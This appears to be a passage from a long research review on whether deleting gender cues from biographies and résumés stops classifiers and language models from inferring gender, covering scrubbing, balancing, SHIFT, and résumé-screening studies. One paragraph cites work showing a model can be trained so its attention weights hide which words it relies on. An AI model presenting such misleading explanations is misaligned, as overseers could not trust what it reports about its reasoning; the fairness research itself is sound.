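De-Arteaga and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once on the original text and once on scrubbed text. To scrub the text, they deleted the subject's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. They left in "husband", "wife", "mother" and "women". They used three kinds of classifier: a logistic regression on which words are present, a logistic regression on the average of the words' embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings), and a recurrent neural network with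 attention.

### How much gender information survives scrubbing

Most of the nurses in the collection are women and most of the surgeons are men. A model that recognises the occupation can therefore guess the gender better than chance, even if male and female nurses write the same way. To test whether scrubbed biographies still revealed gender in other ways, De-Arteaga and colleagues built a sample in which occupation doesn't help predict it. They discarded every occupation with fewer than 1,000 training biographies of either gender, which left 21, and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each. This gave 42,000 biographies, on which guessing is right 50% of the time.

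De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained new models to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. The logistic regression on word presence was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. Scrubbing therefore left some information about gender that a retrained model could use, though much less than if the pronouns had remained. Men's and women's biographies evidently differ even within the same occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or have different specialisms. The reason matters because a word that reveals a specialism also describes a qualification.

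De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition. The curtain hides the musician, but the panel can still hear their shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet. The equivalent for text would be deleting the remaining words that correlate with gender. The researchers plotted every word in the vocabulary by its frequency and its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would be infeasible. There are too many, as in the invented case of the 101 weak cues.

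Larger models find more signs of gender in the text. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to predict gender from the whole collection, and it reached 99% accuracy on the original biographies. They then replaced every first name on a standard list with "Sam" and swapped other gendered words using a dictionary. A newly trained RoBERTa still reached 90%.

That 90% is not directly comparable with De-Arteaga and colleagues' 68.2%. RoBERTa was trained on far more biographies, and it could use the imbalance between occupations, which the smaller sample removes. A list of common first names probably also misses some unusual ones. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from RoBERTa being a better model.

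Jourdan and colleagues also calculated how well one can predict gender from the occupation alone, by always guessing the commoner gender in that occupation:

accuracy = Σ P(occupation) × max( P(woman | occupation), P(man | occupation) ), summed over the 28 occupations

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test biographies, so guessing "man" for every surgeon is right 85.4% of the time. Professors are much more evenly split and bring the average down. Over the whole collection, guessing the more common gender in each occupation is right at least 62% of the time. The majority baseline of always guessing "man" is lower, since *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) gives the share of men as 53.7%.

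So gender accuracy has a floor of 62% on any edited text that still identifies every occupation correctly. Deleting words from this collection until gender accuracy reaches 53.7% must also delete information about people's jobs. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a method that lowered gender accuracy to about 56% inside a language model left occupation accuracy at about 74%. RoBERTa's 90% is 28 points above the floor, so most of what it detected did not come from knowing the occupation. In the sample of 21 balanced occupations, the floor is 50%, and the whole excess of 15 to 18 points comes from differences within occupations.

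Recent embedding models give similar results on synthetic data. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 artificial CV profiles, half of them women's, each with a short biography and structured information such as education and experience. They turned the biographies into vectors with nine embedding models and trained a classifier on each model's vectors to predict gender. Accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.5% on the original biographies and from 74.5% to 80.2% on scrubbed ones, with the 80.2% coming from OpenAI's large embedding model. Scrubbing hides much of the information about gender, but a better embedding model may still reveal gender in a text when another model doesn't.

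### Gaps in recognising men and women

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured inequality in the decisions with the true positive rate gap, calculated separately for each occupation. The logistic regression on word presence, trained on the original text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. This makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but among the surgeons that the classifier recognised, the ratio of women to men was

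(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.854 × 0.71) = 0.13

which makes women only 11.6% of them. The same thing happens whenever the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate. In a simulation where the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, the smaller group shrank further each time.

Classifiers tend to recognise women better in occupations with many women, and men better in occupations with many men. The table gives the correlation between the gap and the share of women across the 28 occupations.

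| Model | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing also made the gaps smaller, while the classifiers' overall accuracy stayed about the same. The correlation doesn't reflect this reduction, since halving every gap would leave it unchanged. But some large gaps remained, and they still favoured whichever gender was in the majority.

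The explicit gender indicators that scrubbing removes do influence predictions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other indicators for those of the opposite gender, predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-presence classifier, 12.2% with the averaged-embedding classifier, and 4.6% with the recurrent network. For instance, some female rappers were classified as models until their pronouns were changed to male ones.

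First names also affect how newer language models predict occupations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted one of 470 first names into biographies without names or gendered pronouns, then asked models for the person's occupation. The models were right more often when the name fitted the stereotype of the job. The rest of the biography was identical, so the name must have caused the difference.

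The gaps also persist in unscrubbed text. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a gap of about 6 points between women and men when Llama 3.1 predicts occupations on a reduced version of the collection. The root-mean-square gap across occupations, which keeps gaps in opposite directions from canceling out, is 28.5 points. The small number of people in the rarer occupations may explain part of this larger figure.

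#### Which words replace the pronouns

To see what a classifier uses once the pronouns are gone, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the recurrent network's attention weights. They first summed the weights that a gender classifier gave to each word in the scrubbed biographies. The words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. The researchers then compared how much attention two occupation classifiers gave to these words, one trained with the explicit indicators and one without.

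The classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the original classifier did. The weights of "husband" and "wife" also rose, but by less. As with "ballet" and "recital", a ranking from the original classifier would have understated how useful "women" became after scrubbing.

The classifier also gave weight to "women" in occupations where the gap was small or absent, so using the word does not always produce unequal decisions. The word can also describe the work itself, as in a clinic for women's health. In addition, attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that researchers can train a model to give little attention to chosen words and still rely on them. Its tests included surgeons' and physicians' biographies from this collection. De-Arteaga and colleagues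 did not train their network this way, but the result makes a rise in attention weaker evidence than a change in predictions after deleting the word.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave original biographies to the network trained without pronouns. It placed much more attention on "she" than the network trained on the original text did, even though "she" had never appeared in its training data for this task. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which already contained information about "she" from other text. A developer who deletes words from the training data therefore also has to delete them from the text the classifier receives in use.

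### Repeated deletion

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) ran a deletion loop on these biographies. They had trained RoBERTa to predict occupations and then tested its internal representation with a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from another model's internal numbers. The probe identified gender with 90.7% accuracy on the original biographies and 68.8% after ordinary scrubbing. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so chance was 50%.

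To find the source of the remaining gender information, the researchers ran the attribute version of the loop on the scrubbed text. In each round, they trained a new logistic regression to predict gender from the words present, then deleted the ten words that most strongly predicted a woman and the ten that most strongly predicted a man. They repeated the process with five random seeds and listed the most important words, first for all occupations and then for nurses alone.

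| Biographies | Words pointing to a woman | Words pointing to a man |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | husband, women, gender, listed, practices, nurse, specializes, children, ba, child, reading, families, location, place, affiliated, family, experiences, spanish, love, justice | chief, companies, computer, applications, md, accepts, known, doctors, npi, sports, philosoph, problems, rating, no, systems, theory, practicing, software, security, major |
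| Nurses only | husband, women, midwife, providing, book, includes, joining, faculty | holds, emergency, vanderbilt, forces, registered, mental, assistant, president |

A person listing gendered words might think of "husband" and "children", but not of "npi", the abbreviation for the identification number of US health-care providers. Together with "accepts", "rating", "location" and "affiliated", it looks like standard wording from online directories of doctors. "Practices" is associated with women and "practicing" with men, although they are forms of the same verb. The loop may partly have detected which websites list more men, a real correlation in this collection that would be of little use in another.

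Many of the other words describe jobs. "Nurse", "software" and "computer" reveal gender because men and women are unevenly spread over occupations, and a classifier would have trouble doing its task without them. The second run therefore covered only nurses, to hold occupation constant, but some words still predicted gender. "Midwife" was associated with women, and "emergency" and "mental", presumably from "mental health", with men. A hospital would want to know about these specialisms, so even within one occupation the loop doesn't separate irrelevant cues from qualifications.

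"Husband" heads both lists, which is odd because the loop started from scrubbed biographies, and Orgad and colleagues name "husband" among the terms that scrubbing removes. Perhaps this part of the work used a shorter list, like the eleven words of De-Arteaga and colleagues. If so, adding "husband" to that fixed list would have made some of the loop's deletions unnecessary.

Orgad and colleagues do not report how accurately gender could be predicted after any round of deletion, which is the result a developer would most want. They used the loop to explain why scrubbing had left information behind. They also don't give the number of rounds or train an occupation classifier on the further-edited text. The experiment therefore shows that a logistic regression finds plausible substitutes after scrubbing, but not whether deleting 20 or 200 of them brings gender accuracy down from the high sixties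 to 50%, or how much that would lower occupation accuracy.

### Balancing the training data

Orgad and colleagues compared scrubbing with balancing, which leaves the text unchanged but trains the classifier on equal numbers of women's and men's biographies in each occupation. One can balance the data by subsampling, which discards biographies from the larger group, or by oversampling, which repeats biographies from the smaller one.

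Balancing should work because it removes the association between gender and occupation from the training data. If half the nurses and half the surgeons are women, "she" is not evidence for either job, and neither is "husband" to the extent that it only stands in for gender. The classifier can still detect gender, but using it doesn't improve its predictions. Scrubbing leaves the association in the data and removes only the most obvious way to use it.

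The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa with each treatment, using ten random seeds. To check how lasting the effects were, they then froze the language model and retrained only its final layer, which predicts the occupation from the internal representation, on the original data. The correlation in the table is again between the true positive rate gap and the share of women in the occupation. The average gap ignores direction and is the researchers' total for each treatment divided by the 28 occupations.

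| Training data | Correlation | Correlation after retraining | Average gap | Average gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 | 0.777 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Scrubbed | 0.704 | 0.714 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Balanced by subsampling | 0.319 | 0.704 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Balanced by oversampling | 0.729 | 0.813 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points |

Before the retraining, subsampling was clearly the best treatment. It also left accuracy unchanged at 86.1%, while scrubbing lowered it to 85.1%. This is surprising given how much data subsampling discards. About 15% of the surgeons are women, for example, so balancing that group means discarding roughly 70% of its biographies. Presumably enough biographies remain in a collection of nearly 400,000, but a smaller collection might not have enough.

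But retraining the final layer on the original data undid most of the improvement. The correlation rose from 0.319 to 0.704, almost the same as with scrubbing. Scrubbing had reduced the correlation much less at first, but nearly all of that reduction remained after retraining.

Orgad and colleagues' measurements of the internal representation help explain the difference. They used a probe to calculate compression, the factor by which the representation shortens a record of everyone's gender. A higher number means gender is easier to extract. It was 10.1 for RoBERTa before any training on occupations, 4.1 after training on the original data, 3.6 after subsampling and 1.7 after scrubbing. Subsampling left almost as much gender information in the model as ordinary training did, but the final layer had learned not to use it.

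In another experiment, the researchers isolated the role of that layer by leaving the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and training only a final layer on top. Subsampling reduced the correlation from 0.839 to 0.158, while scrubbing reduced it only to 0.814. The underlying representation was the same, so a model's decisions can become considerably more equal while gender remains very easy to read from its internal state.

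Oversampling did badly on nearly every measure. Compression rose to 8.5, so gender became easier to extract than after ordinary training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies encourages a model to learn correlations from them. If a developer balances the data by copying biographies of female surgeons, for example, the model may memorise them.

Orgad and colleagues calculated the correlations from the share of women in their training data. When they used official figures for the American workforce instead, the pattern of results changed a lot, and they concluded that measures of this kind are less reliable than they look. The average gaps don't depend on that choice. They support the same ranking before retraining, but after retraining, scrubbing does slightly better than subsampling.

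The better remedy depends on who will use the result. A company that trains one classifier and controls its final layer gets more from balancing. Someone who passes the text or the model on to others can't rely on balancing, because the next user may train on unbalanced data. Balancing also doesn't stop a person or program from inferring gender from the biography. A developer could use both remedies, but Orgad and colleagues did not test the combination on this task.

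Scrubbing looks more effective in the experiment with synthetic CVs. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models on suitability scores with a built-in gender bias, then checked how many of the 100 candidates with the best unbiased scores appeared in each model's top 100. With RoBERTa embeddings of the original biographies, the model's top 100 included 90% of the men in that group and 35% of the women. With scrubbed biographies, it included 80% and 67%. The gap shrank from 55 percentage points to 13, although a classifier could still predict gender from the scrubbed text with 77% accuracy.

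They compared this with adversarial training, which teaches a model to predict the score while penalising it for keeping information about gender. Adversarial training on the original biographies generally left larger gaps than scrubbing did. With RoBERTa embeddings, though, it found 90% of the men and 69% of the women, more of both than scrubbing found. Anyone who cares only about the gap would prefer scrubbing here, but the candidates it overlooked might prefer adversarial training.

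Scrubbing probably works so well on these profiles because the bias in the scores is tied to gender itself, which names and pronouns predict best. In the real biographies, the labels are people's actual occupations, and many words predict both occupation and gender.

### Nurses and professors: a case where deletion worked

In one experiment on the same biographies, deleting a handful of words was nearly enough to remove the classifier's gender bias. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed the experiment as a worst case for their own method. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession were perfectly correlated and the labels did not indicate which one the classifier should learn. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

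A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, mostly learned gender. On the balanced test, its answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. In the group where it did worst, it was right about the profession only 24.4% of the time.

Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, edits the model instead of the text. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a meaning that people can recognise. The method has four steps:

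1. Use an approximation based on integrated gradients to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that promotes female-associated language in women's biographies. Switching these off raised profession accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining then raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

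In his 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua used a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and training a new probe on the biased set. The table compares his results with those of Marks and colleagues.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data, no treatment | 61.9% | 24.4% |
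| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Balanced training data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Hua, who reports 63% for the untreated classifier, thus matched SHIFT with a word list that anyone could write in a minute. But the match depends on which layer of the language model the probe is applied to. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion did 6.6 points worse than SHIFT with retraining. One possible reason is that later layers combine words into broader patterns, including some associated with gender, but Hua does not test this.

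Hua also found that much of SHIFT's effect came from individual words. Ten of the 55 features belong to the model's embedding layer, which represents tokens before the model has combined them. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, and switching off the other 45 gave 84%. The difference was larger in the worst group, at 72.3% compared with 58.5%.

#### Why this case is easy

The biographies of nurses and professors differ so much that vocabulary is enough to tell the two jobs apart. After deleting the gendered words, Hua got 92.7% with another model using only the average of the token embeddings, without any of the later layers. The full collection has 28 occupations, and some of them resemble each other. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a classifier may use gender to distinguish physicians from surgeons, whose texts are similar but whose gender ratios are not. In such a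 pair, a weak proxy helps the classifier more because the words about the job help less.

In the training set, gender and profession are also equally good cues. Pronouns occur in almost every biography, so gender is easier to learn while they are present. "Husband" occurs in far fewer. After the pronouns are deleted, words about nursing and teaching are probably more frequent and more reliable than the remaining gender cues, and the classifier learns profession instead. This can happen even if the deletion leaves some information about gender, as long as gender becomes harder to learn than profession.

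Finally, the test measures how often the profession classifier's answers match gender labels, not how well gender can still be predicted. Marks and colleagues report a match of only 52% after SHIFT and retraining. This is a good result because it shows that the classifier's decisions no longer follow gender, but a new classifier trained to predict gender from the same representation might do much better than 52%. Hua's deletions are similar to the scrubbing done by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who could still predict gender afterward with 65% to 68% accuracy, so his edited biographies very likely reveal gender as well.

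#### The reply from Samuel Marks

Samuel Marks, the SHIFT paper's first author, agreed with the main criticism in a comment on Hua's post. He said the experiment showed that the method works as intended, since switching off the features removed enough information to stop the classifier from relearning gender, but did not show that it beats simpler alternatives. He thinks people often underrate the importance of that comparison.

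Marks found it shaky to argue that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail there. If SHIFT succeeded on this task only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it could fail on the same tasks as deletion. He considered the results without the embedding features very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and said that only tests on other tasks could settle the question. Researchers still use the nurse and professor test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with SHIFT, and does not list word deletion among its baselines.

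The one advantage Marks did see in SHIFT is that it can expose a misleading cue nobody has noticed, whereas the writer of a word list has to know the cue beforehand. The deletion loop can do this too, as "npi" and "vanderbilt" show, but it would work poorly on this training set. Every woman in it is a nurse and every man a professor, so a model trained to predict gender would give high weights to "nursing" and "professor", and the loop would delete words about profession along with words about gender. SHIFT avoids this only because a person looks at each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the job.

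## Résumés: deleting up to 40,000 gender-predictive features

The biographies are a substitute for the résumés that employers screen. Amazon began building programs to screen résumés in 2014, according to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The programs, which gave job applicants one to five stars, were trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The system marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

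Amazon then edited the programs to be neutral to these terms, which is roughly one round of the decision version of the loop, done by hand. People who knew the project told Dastin that this didn't rule out other proxies. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to list as gendered words. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's report relies on anonymous sources and gives no figures for how much the edits helped.

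Parasurama and Sedoc carried out a much longer series of deletions and measured the result at each step.

### Matching men and women

Parasurama and Sedoc used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. As with the biographies, a model could learn a lot about gender just by recognising the occupation. To limit this, they paired each man with a woman who had the same degree in the same field, similar skills, and experience within two years of his.

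To compare skills, they averaged the embeddings of the skills, job titles and job-related keywords in each résumé. A pair needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the two averages point in the same direction. They matched each man with the most similar woman who qualified and dropped men without a suitable match, which left 348,000 résumés, half of them from women.

They also calculated a within-job AUROC, which compares only applicants to the same job posting and averages the results across postings. This is closer to what a screening program does, because it never has to compare accountants with programmers.

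### Removing names, gendered words and hobbies

The first model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, with extra weight for rare words. Parasurama and Sedoc removed information in three stages and trained a new model after each:

- names, email addresses, LinkedIn IDs and web links
- 29 gendered words, including "she", "waitress", "fraternity" and "mother"
- every hobby on Wikipedia's list of hobbies

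| Résumés | Removed | AUROC | Within-job AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Matched | Names and IDs | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Matched | Names, IDs and gendered words | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matched | Names, IDs, gendered words and hobbies | 0.75 | 0.72 |

After all three stages, the model still ranked a random member of one gender above a random member of the other in three out of four pairs. The within-job scores were only slightly lower, so the model was not relying mainly on which jobs people had applied for.

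Removing hobbies made almost no difference, which is surprising because they seem an obvious proxy for gender. Perhaps few applicants to IT firms list them, or other words carry the same information. A word like "ballet" can strongly predict gender in the few résumés that contain it but have little effect on a score averaged over 348,000.

A more capable model recovered much of the gender signal that the deletions had hidden. On the text without names, gendered words or hobbies, BigBird, a language model designed for long documents, reached an AUROC of 0.82. In an earlier version of the experiment, a similar model, Longformer, reached 0.80. These models process words in context, so they can pick up differences in style and résumé structure that remain after listed words are deleted.

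### Deleting the features with the highest SHAP values

Parasurama and Sedoc then ranked the remaining features by SHAP value and deleted more and more of them, starting from the top.

| Features deleted | BigBird's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

Even for this one model, the information about gender was spread across very many features. Deleting 10,000 of them removed less than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. This is much closer to the invented example of the 101 weak cues than to "ballet" and "recital".

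The scores in this table measure something different from those in the previous one, because Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the features only from the test résumés and did not retrain BigBird. The fall from 0.85 to 0.75 came from retrained models, so it shows how much a new model could still learn about gender. The fall from 0.82 to 0.54 shows only that the original model could no longer predict gender well, and a model retrained on the reduced résumés might still be able to.

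Using AUROC avoids the threshold problem from the example of the 101 words. But it doesn't help with words that BigBird hardly used because a better cue was available during training, or with how unfamiliar a résumé becomes after losing thousands of its usual words.

#### What retraining would have added

A retrained test would train a new BigBird on the edited résumés at each cut-off. With 40,000 features deleted, the new model's score could hardly be lower than 0.54, since the old model already achieves that. It could be much higher. Deleting the same features from every résumé cannot add information about gender, so the upper limit is the score the best possible model could achieve before the deletions, which is at least 0.82. The experiment does not show where in this range the retrained score would fall.

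Retraining would also have produced a new ranking at each step, which might have revealed substitutes that the original SHAP values did not. If training BigBird repeatedly took too much compute, a new word-frequency model at each cut-off would have been a quick check. It could not have detected everything that BigBird can, but an AUROC of, say, 0.65 after 40,000 deletions would have shown that the remaining words still predicted gender.

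### The effect on predicting callbacks

Deleting words that reveal gender is useful only if the résumé still contains enough information to assess the applicant. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict whether an applicant had received a callback, using the résumé and details of the job, such as the company, location and required skills. They then compared how well callbacks and gender could each be predicted after the same deletions.

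The callback model's performance held up until somewhat more than 10,000 deletions had reduced gender AUROC to about 0.7, and then it declined. Parasurama and Sedoc write that the deletions that hid gender perfectly made the screening model "useless", and they conclude that hiding gender completely from a screening algorithm is impossible without a significant loss of performance.

Thousands of words that help to predict gender evidently contribute little to predicting callbacks, so a firm could delete them without measurably worsening its callback predictions. But the 0.7 is the score of the original gender model, which was not retrained after the deletions. A developer who kept deleting words until a newly trained gender model scored 0.7 would probably have to delete more of them, and the callback model might start to perform worse before then. For the same reason, "perfect" here means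 only that the original gender model could no longer distinguish men from women.

Performing well in this test also means agreeing with past recruiters, so a model that kept all its accuracy may have kept some of their bias. One could check by comparing the model's callback rates, and preferably its true positive rates, for men and women before and after deletion. Parasurama and Sedoc report neither, so the experiment doesn't show whether the deletions made decisions about men and women more equal.

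### Which words reveal gender

Prasanna Parasurama described some of the gender cues in *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), an Emory Goizueta Business School interview about his research on applicants to technology firms. Mentions of dancing and ballet point to women, and mentions of wrestling point to men. Women use more words about feelings and attitudes, such as "warmly" and "closely", while men use more words that present them as getting things done.

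Other cues are harder to guess. Men are more likely than women to put "married" on a résumé, and references to being a parent are among the strongest signs of a male applicant. Parasurama's explanation is that employers tend to see fathers as more responsible and mothers as less reliable, so mentioning children helps men and hurts women. Women are also much less likely to give their address.

An employer loses nothing by deleting mentions of marriage and children, which have nothing to do with writing software. An address is nearly as easy to do without, unless the job requires living nearby. Verbs are harder to delete. "Executed" may be a matter of style, but it may also be the only word in the sentence that describes what the applicant did. A woman who was captain of the women's chess club has some experience of leadership. Deleting only "women's" keeps that experience on the résumé, whereas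 deleting the whole line would remove a qualification to hide her gender.

#### Why debiased embeddings did not help

The example of "married" also helps explain why a standard method for debiasing word embeddings failed. The method finds the direction in the embeddings that runs from masculine to feminine words and removes it, so that "nurse", for instance, is no closer to "she" than to "he". In principle this could hide gender without deleting any words.

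Parasurama and Sedoc trained two gender classifiers on résumés already stripped of names, gendered words and hobbies, one using ordinary embeddings and the other using debiased ones. AUROC was 0.68 with the ordinary embeddings and 0.67 with the debiased ones. The within-job scores were 0.65 and 0.64.

A word's position along the gender direction explained only 3.8% of the variation in its average SHAP value in the gender model. A word with a neutral meaning can still be more common on men's résumés, and removing the gendered part of its meaning doesn't change that. Each classifier was retrained on the embeddings it was tested on, so these results are better evidence that debiasing the embeddings failed than the SHAP deletions are that deleting words worked.

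### From hiding gender to monitoring outcomes

Another paper by Parasurama and Sedoc, *Gendered Language in Resumes* (2021), comes closer to measuring decisions. They trained a model to predict gender from 330,000 matched résumés and used its predictions to score how far each résumé departed from what was typical for the applicant's gender. They then compared the scores with real callbacks. Women whose résumés looked more like men's were less likely to get a callback, but men whose résumés looked more like women's were not.

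This result complicates the case for deletion. If recruiters penalise a woman for writing like a man, the penalty depends on their knowing she is a woman. Removing her name might help more than removing the masculine words, or both might be necessary. The result is also a correlation in past decisions, and women with unusual résumés may differ from other women in ways the matching missed.

On his undated research page, Parasurama describes a later project with Sedoc that tests two debiasing methods on hiring data. One repeatedly removes features that predict gender while keeping those relevant to the job. The other is adversarial training, which Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared with scrubbing. In the preliminary results, removing names reduces bias only minimally, while the two methods can eliminate it with a small loss of accuracy. This sounds much better than the earlier conclusion,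 but the two claims may be about different things, since a screening model can stop treating men and women differently while their résumés still reveal gender. The page gives no figures or definition of bias, so it is hard to say how much weight the newer claim deserves.

By the 2024 interview, Parasurama thought the consensus was that "we can't blind the algorithm" to gender. He recommended taking gender into account and monitoring outcomes instead.

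Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied one way of doing this, which is to require the algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Their data also came from eight American technology firms and covered 799,000 applicants, 60% of them men. An average posting drew 233 applicants, about 36 of whom passed the first screening. In simulations based on these data, for jobs where women were a minority of applicants, the rule raised women's share from 31% of applicants to 50% of the shortlist. After hiring managers made their choices, the share fell to 41%. For engineering and technical jobs, the corresponding shares were 23%, 50% and 36%.

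This drop can happen even if managers are unbiased. To fill half the shortlist with women from a smaller pool, the algorithm has to accept women with lower scores than the men. If managers look for the same things as the algorithm, they will rate those women lower too. Balancing the shortlist, like deleting words from résumés, therefore doesn't determine what managers decide. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest shortlisting good candidates whom managers would tend to overlook.

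### Language models and anonymised résumés

Many newer screening tools prompt a large language model instead of training a classifier on a firm's own records. Such a model has already learned roughly which hobbies and clubs are more common among women, so it can infer gender without labelled résumés.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with 100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore, none of which contained a name. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, which gave 4,000 variants with identical qualifications. Language models identified the applicant's gender with macro F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers also varied how much of the added information one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, received.

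| Information included | Macro F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.98 |

Hobbies matter a great deal in this study, whereas removing them from the real IT résumés changed almost nothing. This is probably because Tan and colleagues put stereotyped hobbies, such as baking pastries or building custom PCs, into every variant, while real applicants list such hobbies less consistently. They say that their results measure how vulnerable the models are to conspicuous cues, not how much discrimination happens in practice.

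Unlike the deletion experiment on IT résumés, theirs measured decisions. When 18 models scored the résumés one by one, those with male cues ranked above those with female cues in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. Ethnicity made a bigger difference. When the models compared each résumé with a version without any cues, men did better than women only among Chinese and Caucasian applicants. Part of the gap could reflect skills, since a robotics club might reasonably count in someone's favour. Skills are unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

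Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated the effect of names from that of wording. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, each prompted to act as two kinds of recruiter, they varied the name, title and pronouns independently of the descriptions. Descriptions typical of men, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic", raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, while a male name with its title and pronouns raised it in four.

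Removing names would therefore have left much of the salary gap in place. Not all of that gap is necessarily unfair, since the male versions could describe someone as a "technical lead" and the female ones as a "people manager", and these jobs may well pay differently. The models also included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now far behind the best ones.

Some tests of anonymisation can't detect proxies because they use male and female versions of a résumé that differ only in the name, while the résumés of real men and women differ in other ways too. Removing the name from the test versions leaves two identical texts, which any model will treat alike, apart from random variation.

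#### When a language model writes the résumé

Applicants also use language models to write their résumés, which can introduce proxies that were not in their own material. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered nouns. For example, *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) both became *Fach-mann/-frau*.

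New classifiers trained on the edited text could still predict whether the original prompt had contained a man's or a woman's name. Their AUROC was 0.90 for résumés by ChatGPT, 0.92 for Gemini and 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The strongest cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. The language models used it more for women, while ChatGPT tended to call men *Fachmann*. Neutralising *Fachmann* hid the masculine ending but not the choice of word. Classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing German from Turkish names.

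A deletion loop might do better on these résumés than on the American ones. The classifiers for ChatGPT's text used only about five words on average, and *Fachkraft* was among them in all 30 repetitions. But these classifiers were lasso models, so correlated words they left out may carry the same information. Leininger and colleagues suggest neutralising such word choices before screening, but they did not delete *Fachkraft* and retrain. They also point out that a classifier's ability to recover gender is not direct evidence of hiring discrimination.

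#### Editing the model instead of the résumé

Some proxies are qualifications that an employer will not want to delete. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. Some applicants were given a group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others one from Georgetown or Emory. Language models could infer race from the group and became biased. In wider tests with realistic company descriptions and strict hiring limits, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even when prompted not to discriminate. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points.

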